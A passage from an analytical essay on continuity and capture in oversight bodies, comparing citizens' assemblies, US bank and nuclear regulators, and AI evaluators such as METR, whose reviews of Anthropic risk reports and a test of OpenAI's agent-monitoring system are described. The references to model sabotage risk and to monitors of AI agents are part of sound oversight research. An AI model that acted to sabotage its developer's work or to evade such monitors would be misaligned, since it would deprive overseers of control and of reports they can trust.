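Parliament first planned one to three assemblies a year, but following up on several at once overloaded the staff and the Council, so it settled on five per parliamentary term. It also now requires at least one topic to come from its own leadership, which may make politicians more interested in the recommendations but gives them more control over what the assemblies discuss. Velghe and colleagues have observed the system since its conception, so they know it unusually well but lack a newcomer's perspective.

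The first climate assembly in Brussels made 80 recommendations. Missions Publiques' *Citizens' Climate Assembly of Brussels, 1st Cycle Report* says the number complicated the follow-up, and that a member of the follow-up committee regretted the administration's technical jargon. The committee handed over to its successor, which thanked it for "clearing the ground". But El Herfi and colleagues found that the government had carried out few concrete measures, and the 2024 elections left the assembly's future uncertain. The assembly has both a legal basis and a follow-up committee, so these are evidently not enough to secure results.

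Paris has had more success. The city council adopted the first assembly's proposals, and in July 2024 it passed a bill on homelessness that the assembly had drafted. Chwalisz, in *From Recommendations to Implementation*, calls this the first time a major political body had directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly. Members had worked with politicians and civil servants on the final stages. This close contact probably made the bill easier to pass, but such contact could also turn citizens into insiders.

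The evidence on learning is mixed. In the last working session of the virtual worlds panel, Petit and Oleart heard a participant ask for a definition of the metaverse, even though members had already met inside a virtual world. One member of the Belgian AI panel questioned whether the panel knew enough to comment on the economy. In Ostbelgien, Velghe and colleagues found that one assembly was often not enough to give people unused to politics the confidence to take more ownership of the process. That is an argument for letting some of them serve again.

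El Herfi and colleagues warn that members of long processes may lose motivation or drop out, while those in short ones may feel they had too little time. They don't give comparable dropout rates, and the 5% dropout rate at the Belgian AI panel, which met over three paid weekends, is a poor guide to a term of several years. Dropout also matters more if the people who leave differ from those who stay, as they may, because some people have less free time than others.

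### The case for short terms

Ostbelgien's designers limited Council terms to 18 months to avoid long terms like those in parliament and to give every resident the opportunity to take part, according to OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy. With 24 seats and 18-month terms, about 160 people can serve in ten years, compared with 24 if the members stayed the same.

People who favour short terms also fear that members will become insiders. Members get to know ministers, learn which proposals officials consider realistic, and may stop making the others. Petit and Oleart saw organisers enlist former panel members to recommend the format to newcomers. These former members may have good advice, but they are also people who liked the experience enough to return.

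Volunteering makes this problem worse at each stage. OIDP puts the acceptance rate for invitations in Ostbelgien at about 10%. If half of those who served on an assembly were willing to join the Council, it would draw on about 5% of the people first invited. Stratification can keep ages and sexes in proportion, but those 5% probably care more about politics, or have more free time, than the rest. El Herfi and colleagues cite research in which people saw an assembly as less legitimate when its membership was socially or politically skewed.

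The philosopher Cristina Lafont goes further, arguing that citizens who were not selected have no good reason to defer blindly to those who were. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many," she writes, in a passage that Petit and Oleart quote. Rotating the members does not resolve this objection, since even a new panel consists of a few people whom other citizens did not choose. But the objection is stronger against a body that keeps its members for years, and weaker against one that only advises.

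### Does being asked again change people?

Survey researchers have measured part of this problem, which they call *panel conditioning*. Taking part in earlier surveys can change people's answers or their behaviour. Someone who answers questions about politics every month might start following the news, and would then no longer represent people who don't.

In *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, Pew Research Center (2021) looked for such changes in its American Trends Panel. Members who joined in 2014 had been invited to as many as 74 surveys. Pew found no evidence that conditioning had biased its estimates of news consumption, political discussion, party support or voting, though it did find a slight rise in voter registration. NORC, which runs another large American survey panel, also found at most minor effects, probably limited to situations such as asking the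 same questions repeatedly. But Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2024), in *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study*, call conditioning a major threat to response quality and say earlier research gave no clear picture of when it occurs.

Pew's main estimates showed no detectable bias after as many as 74 survey invitations, while Belgian panel members' trust in AI rose by 1.2 points over three weekends of discussion. The questions were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but an obvious reason for the contrast is that a survey mostly asks people what they think, whereas a citizen panel also gives them information and has them argue.

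The survey evidence therefore gives little reason to worry about asking the same people again, but the Belgian figures suggest that members can stop resembling the public within a single panel. If that happened on a standing panel, returning members would start the next round with a trust score of 3.8, while newcomers would start at 2.6. The returning members would be a poor sample of current public opinion, but they might still be good judges of a detailed proposal, because a panel is meant to produce informed opinion.

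Organisers could test this by giving new and returning members the same briefing on a new AI system and comparing their answers. If the two groups agreed, long service would have done little to distort members' judgment on that question. If they disagreed, their written reasons might show whether the returning members knew something relevant or had grown used to the technology.

### What a panel on AI needs to remember

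The organisers in Belgium left out explanations of how AI works because they thought technical details could soon be obsolete and that the members' expertise was social and human. Members of another British panel, which advised a research programme on public involvement in AI, agree, writing in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025) that after a year they are still not technology experts, but are experts in their own lives.

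A judgment such as "AI should help people at work without replacing them" can outlast many model versions, partly because it is vague. An employer could not use it to decide whether to let a new system handle half of its customer complaints. Petit and Oleart also observed that the Belgian members had no common understanding of AI in their early discussions, so leaving out technical briefings was a drawback even for a panel concerned with values.

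More specific judgments often depend on facts that change. For example, a panel might approve an AI system for reading X-rays on condition that a doctor checks every result, after being told that the system misses one tumour in ten. Two years later, a new version misses one in a hundred. If the members wanted a doctor involved because of the errors, a panel should consider the question again. If they wanted patients to be able to question a human being, the condition still holds. The next panel could not tell which reason the members had from a record of the vote alone.

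Panels therefore need to record their reasons and the facts each judgment depends on. Ostbelgien has moved in this direction for a different purpose. Its parliament could not use some early recommendations because they were too vague or duplicated existing measures. Organisers then encouraged members to explain their recommendations more fully, so that lawmakers could work with an idea even when they could not adopt its wording.

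A small standing council could use such records to decide when to convene a new panel on AI. Experts would need to advise it on whether a system had changed enough to matter, but council members would not have to test the system themselves. The new panel would receive a current technical briefing and its predecessor's reasons, preferably after its members had discussed their first reactions, so that the old answer did not steer them. Some questions would need a new panel even if the technology stayed the same, because what people want from AI may change after they have lived with it for several years.

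## Regulators that grew close or lost staff

A standing citizens' council can rely on its secretary and files when members leave. Government regulators have far more staff and files, but investigators have described agencies where the same official could deal with a company for years, and agencies that lost much of their experience within months. Statistical studies of inspections and bank ratings measure how results differ between overseers. Reports on a single agency can't measure this, but they describe what happens between an examiner's first draft and the final report, when a finding can be dropped before it is counted in any statistics.

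### Case managers at the FDIC

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at US banks and supervises about 2,900 of those banks. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined why supervisors had not taken enforcement action over problems they had known about at both banks since 2018. GAO's report, *Bank Supervision* (2024), draws on documents from 60 banks and interviews with 109 examiners at the three federal agencies that supervise banks.

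At the FDIC, an examiner in charge leads a bank's examination. A case manager in a regional office reviews the draft report, helps plan corrective action and is the bank's main contact at the agency. The FDIC requires examiners in charge to rotate. At small banks, they may not do more than two examinations in a row, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. Case managers had no such limit, even at the 55 large or complex banks that the FDIC examines continuously. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) rotated people in similar roles every five years.

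GAO interviewed FDIC examiners from four banks. At two of them, examiners said managers had made substantial changes or deletions without consulting them. One examiner in charge did not know findings were missing until seeing the final report as it went to the bank. Examiners also said case managers had held possibly inappropriate informal meetings with banks. GAO concluded that long assignments could create close relationships and threaten case managers' independence.

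The interviews are better evidence of weak procedures than of capture. In one of the examples, management added a violation without explaining why, which a manager trying to please the bank would be unlikely to do. GAO also did not report how long the case managers involved had dealt with their banks, so nobody can tell whether those who had done so longest interfered most.

### The FDIC's defence of continuity

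Doreen Eberley, the FDIC's director of supervision, rejected the rotation proposal in a letter that GAO printed with its findings. She objected that GAO had not interviewed the managers the examiners accused. She wrote that managers sometimes changed findings because the evidence did not support them, and that the changes did not always favour the bank. She added that the average case manager oversaw more than 26 banks and visited them only occasionally, and that case managers were a safeguard against examiners who grew too close to the banks. GAO had described case managers similarly in 2020.

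Eberley also argued that a case manager who stays makes communication with the bank and state supervisors more consistent when examiners in charge rotate. The FDIC had in effect adopted the arrangement that theory suggests for AI, in which testers rotate and contacts serve longer. It ran the same risk of capture among the longer-serving staff.

GAO replied that it had promised the examiners anonymity because some feared retaliation, and that it had later asked FDIC management about what it heard. It narrowed its proposal to the large and complex banks. The average of 26 banks is a weak defence against the narrower proposal, because it mostly reflects the 2,853 other banks that the FDIC examines in the ordinary way. Eberley's complaint that GAO heard only one side of each incident is stronger, because a case manager who had removed a poorly supported finding would have looked to the examiner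 much like one who was protecting the bank.

GAO found a clearer failure in the records of the FDIC, which tracked its most serious warnings to banks centrally but not its ordinary recommendations. When GAO asked for data on the recommendations, FDIC staff had to compile it by hand from examiners' spreadsheets, and for small banks they would have had to extract it from examination documents. In August 2023 the FDIC had told examiners to consider stronger action when a bank left a problem uncorrected until the next examination. An individual team might remember which problems were old, but headquarters had no easy way to check that every team applied the policy. An FDIC analyst told GAO that the lack of central tracking also made it harder to spot the same problem at several banks.

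| GAO's proposal to the FDIC | FDIC's reply in October 2024 | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record all recommendations to banks centrally | Agreed | Carried out by August 2025 |
| Consult the examination team before changing findings on large banks | Generally agreed | Carried out |
| Consider rotating case managers for large banks | Disagreed | Still open |

GAO's record of its recommendations gives the status of the first proposal, and its letter of 8 June, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), gives the status of the other two. In that letter, GAO again urged the FDIC to adopt rotation. In less than two years the FDIC had accepted better records and wider consultation, but it still refused to limit how long a case manager could stay.

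### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest US banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had failed to catch the risks behind the financial crisis. Beim had also advised it in 1997, when he recommended that examiners learn more about how banks made their money and monitor them continuously instead of once a year.

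This time Beim and a team of eight senior employees interviewed dozens of their colleagues. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in its 2014 account of the review that examiners feared contradicting their bosses and that managers seeking consensus softened findings at successive layers of review. Some employees thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference". Specialists in particular risks complained that the *relationship managers*, the examiners stationed inside a bank, controlled access to it.

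One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. If it describes a common experience, moving examiners every few years could not have solved the problem, because newcomers would have adopted the agency's attitude long before they were due to leave. One would expect this if the agency as a whole, rather than any one official, had grown close to the industry. But Beim's only evidence of how quickly it happened was this one comment, which appeared in a footnote.

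The New York Fed treated the review as confidential, and Beim told ProPublica that he never heard from Dudley about it again. The review became public in 2011, when a commission investigating the crisis released it among hundreds of other documents. At least one of the employees who had helped Beim, Michael Silva, carried its lessons into later work, leading the New York Fed's team at the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

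### The dispute over Carmen Segarra

In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years in bank compliance, and placed her on Silva's team. She spent nearly seven months examining whether Goldman had a firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy, and concluded that it did not. In April 2012 specialists stationed at other banks met to compare conclusions. According to Segarra and another examiner who was there, they agreed that Goldman's policies fell short.

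The next month, a colleague pointed out that Goldman's code of conduct, published on its website, had a section on conflicts of interest. Silva pressed Segarra to drop her view that Goldman had no policy, and suggested writing that it had the basic pieces of one and needed to improve it greatly. Segarra replied that the code did not meet the Federal Reserve's guidance. Two compliance experts who later read the code for ProPublica agreed with her. She offered to show senior officials her evidence and said they could overrule her after she had submitted her conclusion. A week later Silva fired her, saying that the bank had lost confidence in her because she would "substitute [her] own judgment for everyone else's."

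Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The New York Fed said it fired her purely for poor performance and rejected her allegations about its supervision. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. Some colleagues had found Segarra abrasive, while another called her "a breath of fresh air". She sued under a law that protects whistleblowers, but a judge dismissed the case because the facts did not fit that law, without deciding whether her account was right. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015).

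Long tenure can't explain this dispute, since Segarra was new to the agency and Silva, though he had worked there since 1992, had never been an examiner. Silva was also willing to challenge Goldman. In January 2012 he objected to a deal in which Goldman, for a fee of about $40 million, temporarily took over shares from the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander appear to hold more capital. He called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to keep Goldman's executives nervous, but the New York Fed's chief lawyer warned him not to claim powers that the agency did not have. Some of the apparent deference may have been a lack of legal authority. Evaluators of AI models often have no power to stop a release either, so a mild response from them is not by itself a sign of capture.

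In a meeting about the same deal, another examiner worried that pushing too hard would discourage Goldman from volunteering such information, even though the law already required banks to answer the New York Fed's questions. An AI evaluator who can see a model only with its developer's permission would have much more reason to worry.

The recordings are unusually direct evidence of how managers tried to change a finding, but one party to the dispute chose what to record. They show pressure to agree with colleagues more clearly than any personal tie to the bank. They also suggest that institutional memory is not enough to change behaviour, because Silva had worked on a review that warned against this kind of pressure.

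### Changes after the dispute

In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, Dudley (2014) told a Senate subcommittee that many of the New York Fed's reforms followed Beim's advice. The New York Fed had moved senior people into the teams at the largest banks, hired more specialists and begun to judge examiners partly on their willingness to share their views. Teams spent more time at headquarters, where they could compare banks and talk to senior managers. Examiners still had to move to another bank after three to five years, which Dudley considered long enough to understand a firm without losing independence.

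A committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve System had also taken over the most consequential decisions about the country's 15 most important financial firms. The New York Fed supplied three of the committee's 16 members. This arrangement limits what one captured official or office can do, although a committee can produce the kind of diluted consensus that Beim criticised.

The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, then examined whether supervisors felt able to disagree. It surveyed more than 700 employees at ten regional Reserve Banks and interviewed more than 240 people (Federal Reserve OIG, 2017). The title of the original 2016 report gives its general conclusion: *Opportunities Exist to Increase Employees' Willingness to Share Their Views*. A passage quoted in American Banker's *Watchdog Finds 'Significant Variability' in Oversight Between Fed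 Banks* adds that all these Reserve Banks found it hard to keep effective managers, New York most of all. An agency may therefore have trouble with both deference and turnover. Replacing managers more often would do little for examiners' confidence if each new manager had to learn the job and win their trust again.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Their offices are on site, so they see maintenance, alarms and shift changes that a visitor would miss. They also meet the same managers and operators every working day. Teams from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine specialised subjects such as fire protection.

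An NRC resident inspector may stay at one plant for up to seven years, up from five. The longer limit lets inspectors and their families move less often and lets the NRC use their knowledge of a plant for longer, but it also gives them more time to form friendships with plant staff. The limit applies throughout the agency, so there are no similar plants with a different limit to compare against when judging whether seven years is too long.

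The New York Fed moved its examiners back towards headquarters, while the NRC still relies on having inspectors at nuclear plants every day. One reason to accept the greater risk that inspectors will grow close to plant staff is that a reactor may run for decades with much of the same equipment. That reason is weaker for stationing evaluators at an AI developer, because its models change so often.

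### A fifth of the staff gone

The FDIC lost 20% of its staff in 2025, and the offices that supervise complex banks and manage bank failures each lost about the same share, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. The FDIC planned further cuts for 2026. Several senior executives also left, according to FDIC OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges 2025* (2026). Alix (2026), in *Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover*, attributes much of the reduction to the federal government's restructuring and retirements, and reports that another 17% of staff are eligible to retire in 2026.

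In a 2026 survey by the trade publication Bank Director, 35% of bank leaders thought their latest examiner was less experienced than those in earlier years. The figure was 42% among leaders of banks whose main regulator was the FDIC.

These are the views of the supervised banks, and the survey did not test what the examiners knew or count the problems they missed. A bank may call an examiner inexperienced because she asks basic questions, misreads a loan file, or objects to something her predecessor let pass. The objection might come from taking a fresh look. The restaurant and factory studies had conflicting results on whether inexperienced inspectors report more or fewer violations, so inexperience alone does not show whether supervision has become stricter or weaker.

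In advice that Alix collected for banks, the consultant Syed Raza recommends treating every examination as the examiner's first visit. The bank should prepare an introduction to its history, business plan, products and key people, and a narrative of what has changed since the last examination. This is sensible and probably saves both sides time, but it also means that when the agency has forgotten the bank's history, the bank supplies it and can choose what to include.

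The same thing could easily happen in AI. A new evaluator might ask the developer which weaknesses earlier testers had found and which of them it had fixed. Even an honest developer could give an incomplete answer because its staff had changed. The evaluator could check the answer only if her organisation had kept records of its past findings and the developer's promises.

The FDIC had a central record of its recommendations ready by August 2025, in the middle of the staff losses, so a new examiner should be able to find out what her predecessors asked a bank to correct. But a list of recommendations leaves out most of what they saw. In 2020 GAO had also advised the FDIC to keep examination documents for longer than one examination cycle for certain banks with satisfactory ratings, according to a summary on the legal news website Mondaq. A supervisor who wants to know when a healthy bank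 began to deteriorate needs the papers from its healthy years. At the pace of AI releases, a regulator that kept papers for only one cycle could lose them almost at once.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on technology, and stopped funding it in 1995. A board of senators and representatives, with equal numbers from each party, oversaw the office. Its staff wrote about 750 studies on subjects from nuclear waste to computer security, usually with help from panels of outside experts and people with a stake in the issue.

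Anyone can still read the reports online, but Congress lost the people who had written them and the routines they used to choose a question, assemble a balanced panel and turn its disagreements into options for legislators. The reports did not cover questions that arose later, and in a field such as computing many soon described machines no longer in use.

GAO took over part of the OTA's work. It began a trial of technology assessments in 2002, seven years after the OTA closed, and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. The work had a permanent staff again, but that staff was part of an agency whose main job is auditing the government, and it had no board of legislators like the OTA's.

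Nobody can say which laws would have been better if the OTA had stayed open, since Congress was free to ignore its advice and had other advisers. The office also did not inspect companies, so its closure is a better comparison for a body that advises on AI policy than for one that tests models. The case does show that closing an institution can end its ability to produce good records even when the existing ones survive.

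### Comparing the remedies

Rotation limits personal ties but requires people who can take over. Suppose the FDIC gave both the examiner in charge and the case manager at each of its 55 large or complex banks a five-year term. In a typical year, a fifth of each group would change. If the two changes were timed independently, about two banks a year would lose both people at once. If a further fifth of the staff left unexpectedly, as in 2025, about seven would. Staggering the terms could prevent most of the planned overlaps, but not the unexpected ones. The FDIC's argument for keeping its case managers in place is therefore stronger after the cuts than when Eberley made it.

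Examiners who rotate between banks may still hope to work for one later, and limits on later employment address that tie. In 1934 Senator James Couzens proposed banning federal bank examiners from working for banks for two years after they left the government. He dropped the idea after supervisors objected that it would ruin morale, because examiners had little to look forward to except a job at a bank. In 2020 GAO made a much milder recommendation, advising the FDIC only to collect information about where departing examiners went next. This would let the agency review the earlier work of examiners who had joined a bank they used to supervise.

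The NRC pairs a resident with visiting specialists, which combines knowledge of a site with some distance from it. The New York Fed had trouble with a similar arrangement. After the crisis, it placed its specialists inside the banks alongside the former relationship managers without clearly defining who had the final say, and the two groups quarrelled over examinations. An AI testing body that used both residents and visitors should decide beforehand who signs which findings. It should also let visiting testers choose some of their own tests, since a resident who guides the whole visit will tend to lead them past things the resident has stopped noticing.

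A second reviewer can catch an examiner's mistakes and leniency, but GAO was worried about the FDIC's case managers, who were themselves second reviewers. GAO wanted managers, examiners and specialists to meet and discuss a finding before anyone changed it, whereas Beim had seen findings grow weaker as more people discussed them. Both can be right, because a meeting makes it harder for one manager to delete a finding quietly but easier for a group to wear down the person who made it.

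Filing the original finding before the discussion would reduce this conflict. Segarra proposed something similar when she offered to submit her conclusion and let her superiors overrule it. A later reader would then have had both her evidence and their reasons. The OCC already documents disagreements between examiners and supervisors. At the FDIC, case managers were supposed to give examiners in charge written reasons for substantive changes, yet some examiners still told GAO that they had not been consulted. Someone outside the chain of command needs to check that managers follow such a rule.

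Such a file would also allow the test missing from the FDIC's dispute with GAO. If managers changed 40 findings in a year, Eberley's defence would look plausible if they had softened about half of them, but not if they had softened 36, unless the evidence for those findings was unusually poor. Years later, the agency could check which deleted warnings had come true.

This is probably the cheapest of the remedies to copy in AI, because it does not require spare evaluators or a permanent office at the developer. An evaluator would file her draft, with the model version she tested, before her managers or the developer could comment on it. Anyone who changed a finding would add a signed reason. A timid evaluator might still not write down what she suspected, but a recorded finding would not be lost just because the person who made it had left.

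## AI oversight bodies at work

When a company corrects its report after an evaluator complains, later readers may never learn what was wrong. In May 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, avoided this problem by publishing two reviews of an argument in an Anthropic report. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The first review covered the report as written, and the second allowed for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

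One correction concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about the model Claude Opus 4.6. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five employees did not at first choose the lowest answer, "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them again and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's letters to the reviewers showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

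The error was small, and METR agreed that the risk was very low, although it thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to show this. Still, a company that often made small errors in its own favour would deserve closer checking, and nobody could notice the pattern unless the errors were recorded. The first version of METR's review preserved the error, although METR had shown Anthropic a draft before finishing either version.

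### Return visits to Anthropic

METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes seven reviews and tests of Anthropic's models, reports and security between October 2025 and November 2026. It also includes three pieces of work on OpenAI. In the latest, from October 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR therefore already has the long relationships that critics of standing bodies worry about, although it negotiates each engagement separately.

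Earlier contact clearly helped with the May review. In March, METR had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. In May, it reused the material Anthropic had given it for that review: a version of the report with five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A new evaluator would have had to request all of this again. But Anthropic could have let a successor read the same files, so the example does not show that the same people had to return.

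METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity and found that people were poor at judging the effect on their own work. This experience made it sceptical of Anthropic's survey, and evaluators could apply the same lesson to any AI developer.

Evaluators who work with several companies can also compare them. The four developers in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator who has worked with all four knows whether one company's explanation for missing data is unusual, which someone who has spent five years with a single developer may not know.

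In May, METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it, and recommended tracking earlier signs of this, such as the efficiency of algorithms. By August, METR was working inside Anthropic on a study of that kind of acceleration. The published documents do not show whether the May review led to the study, and many people were asking the same question by then.

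### The November assessment

Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), describes how METR produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

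They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests. On that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this guess very uncertain.

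According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets a threshold in its safety policy if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less sure in a private version that METR was allowed to read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. From figures in the private version, METR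 calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's public statement was true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two. But the evidence was far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so "about two" would have been more informative. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

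Finding the gap between the two versions required access to the private one. The episode is also some evidence against the fear that repeat evaluators will go easy on a company, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic soon after receiving its deepest access yet. But this is one case, and outsiders cannot tell whether the full evidence would have justified harsher criticism.

### Who decides what the public reads

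Anthropic's control over METR's publications changed within a few months.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the text | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review published in May 2026 | Private supplement, answers to questions, files from March | Veto and redaction | None |
| Review published on 20 October | The internal version of the August report | Veto and redaction | None |
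| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review was the lightest of the three. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, after comments from Anthropic, they had made only minor changes and kept all their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

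On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, who receive company hardware and a place to work, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto their risk analysis.

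Anthropic gave up its veto at about the time it began to redact heavily. The redactions may reflect METR's wider access rather than greater secrecy at Anthropic. A reviewer who sees only a finished report learns little that a competitor could use, but METR had now seen data on how Anthropic trains its models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to have the assessment at all.

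The redactions make it harder to replace METR. If another organisation took over next year, it could read METR's conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a successor would at least know what to request. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them.

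An unredacted copy would help more, provided someone other than Anthropic and METR held it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then pass the report to the next evaluator, who would be bound by the same duty of secrecy. Mowshowitz endorses a more forceful proposal, that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment.

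Even inside METR, few people know the redacted material. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment when she wrote about it. This secrecy protects the developer, but it also means that METR can lose knowledge even when most of its staff stay. If only one person understands a dataset and she has a 20% chance of leaving each year, there is a 49% chance that she will have left within three years.

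Keeping the files longer also increases the risk that someone will steal them. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and later probed its systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic also decided what METR could investigate. According to Bot Mutiny, midway through the assessment the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. METR acknowledged that companies might deny it access later if it criticised the redactions. METR charges Anthropic nothing, but its need for access gives Anthropic influence similar to that of a paying client.

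### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators rely on employees who know where the relevant evidence is and are willing to discuss it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned such discussions. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

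OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

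The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because talking to an evaluator can be part of an employee's job and still include something the employer wanted kept secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened without knowing what Korbak shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A written agreement between the developer and the evaluator could settle in advance which employees may speak to the evaluator, what they may discuss, and who decides in doubtful cases. It would protect employees who follow it and give the company a clear basis for acting against those who do not.

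An evaluator's knowledge of a company should stay useful longer than their knowledge of any one model, but part of it is knowing whom to ask. That part quickly loses value if those people leave or their colleagues become afraid to answer.

### Public bodies in Britain, the United States and Europe

A government body does not depend on developers for its next contract, but political changes can weaken its institutional memory, as the histories of the British and American institutes show.

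| Body | Main task | People | Route to developers' information |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing advanced models | Salaried government staff | Agreements with developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing models and developing voluntary standards | Salaried government staff | Voluntary agreements |
| Scientific panel under the EU AI Act | Advising the European Commission's AI Office and warning it of risks | Up to 60 outside experts with renewable two-year terms | The Commission can demand information at the panel's request |

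The British institute began as a taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. When the government announced the last change, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An institution can stop using some of its staff's skills even if the staff stay. Those who had learned to test models for bias would have had less reason to practise, and their skills may have weakened, since paramedics who went without practice got slower within months.

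On its remaining subjects, the institute has the best record of continuity among public testers because it has run successive models on the same cyber ranges. A public body owns the settings and results of those tests, so they do not disappear if a contractor loses interest.

The US Department of Commerce set up an AI Safety Institute after Britain did. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to act as industry's main contact in the government for testing, and to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Some of the institute's earlier work continued. It had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and in September 2025 OpenAI described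 ongoing joint tests with CAISI.

Neither country's institute started with legal power to enter a developer's offices or take its files. The British results suggest that a voluntary agreement can work well while both sides want it, but a body whose access depends on consent cannot guarantee next year's test. A year without access would leave a gap in its records when a new model made comparison most useful.

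The European panel has a firmer legal basis. The AI Act requires the panel's members to be independent of companies that provide AI models. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission can require information from the model's provider if the panel gives good reasons for needing it. The AI Office can also appoint experts from the panel to evaluate a model.

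If the Commission appointed all 60 panel members together, their terms would end together, and continuity would depend on how many it reappointed. Ostbelgien's citizens' council avoids this weakness by replacing a third of its members at a time. The panel's members also have other jobs, so in practice the AI Office's permanent staff would keep the files and explain past alerts to newcomers.

These bodies draw on some of the same experts. METR says it partners with the British institute, which also helps fund it, and that a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. Sharing expertise spreads good methods quickly. But if METR's methods missed something, the public bodies might miss it too, and their agreement with METR would then be weaker evidence than it appeared.

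### Auditors by 31 December

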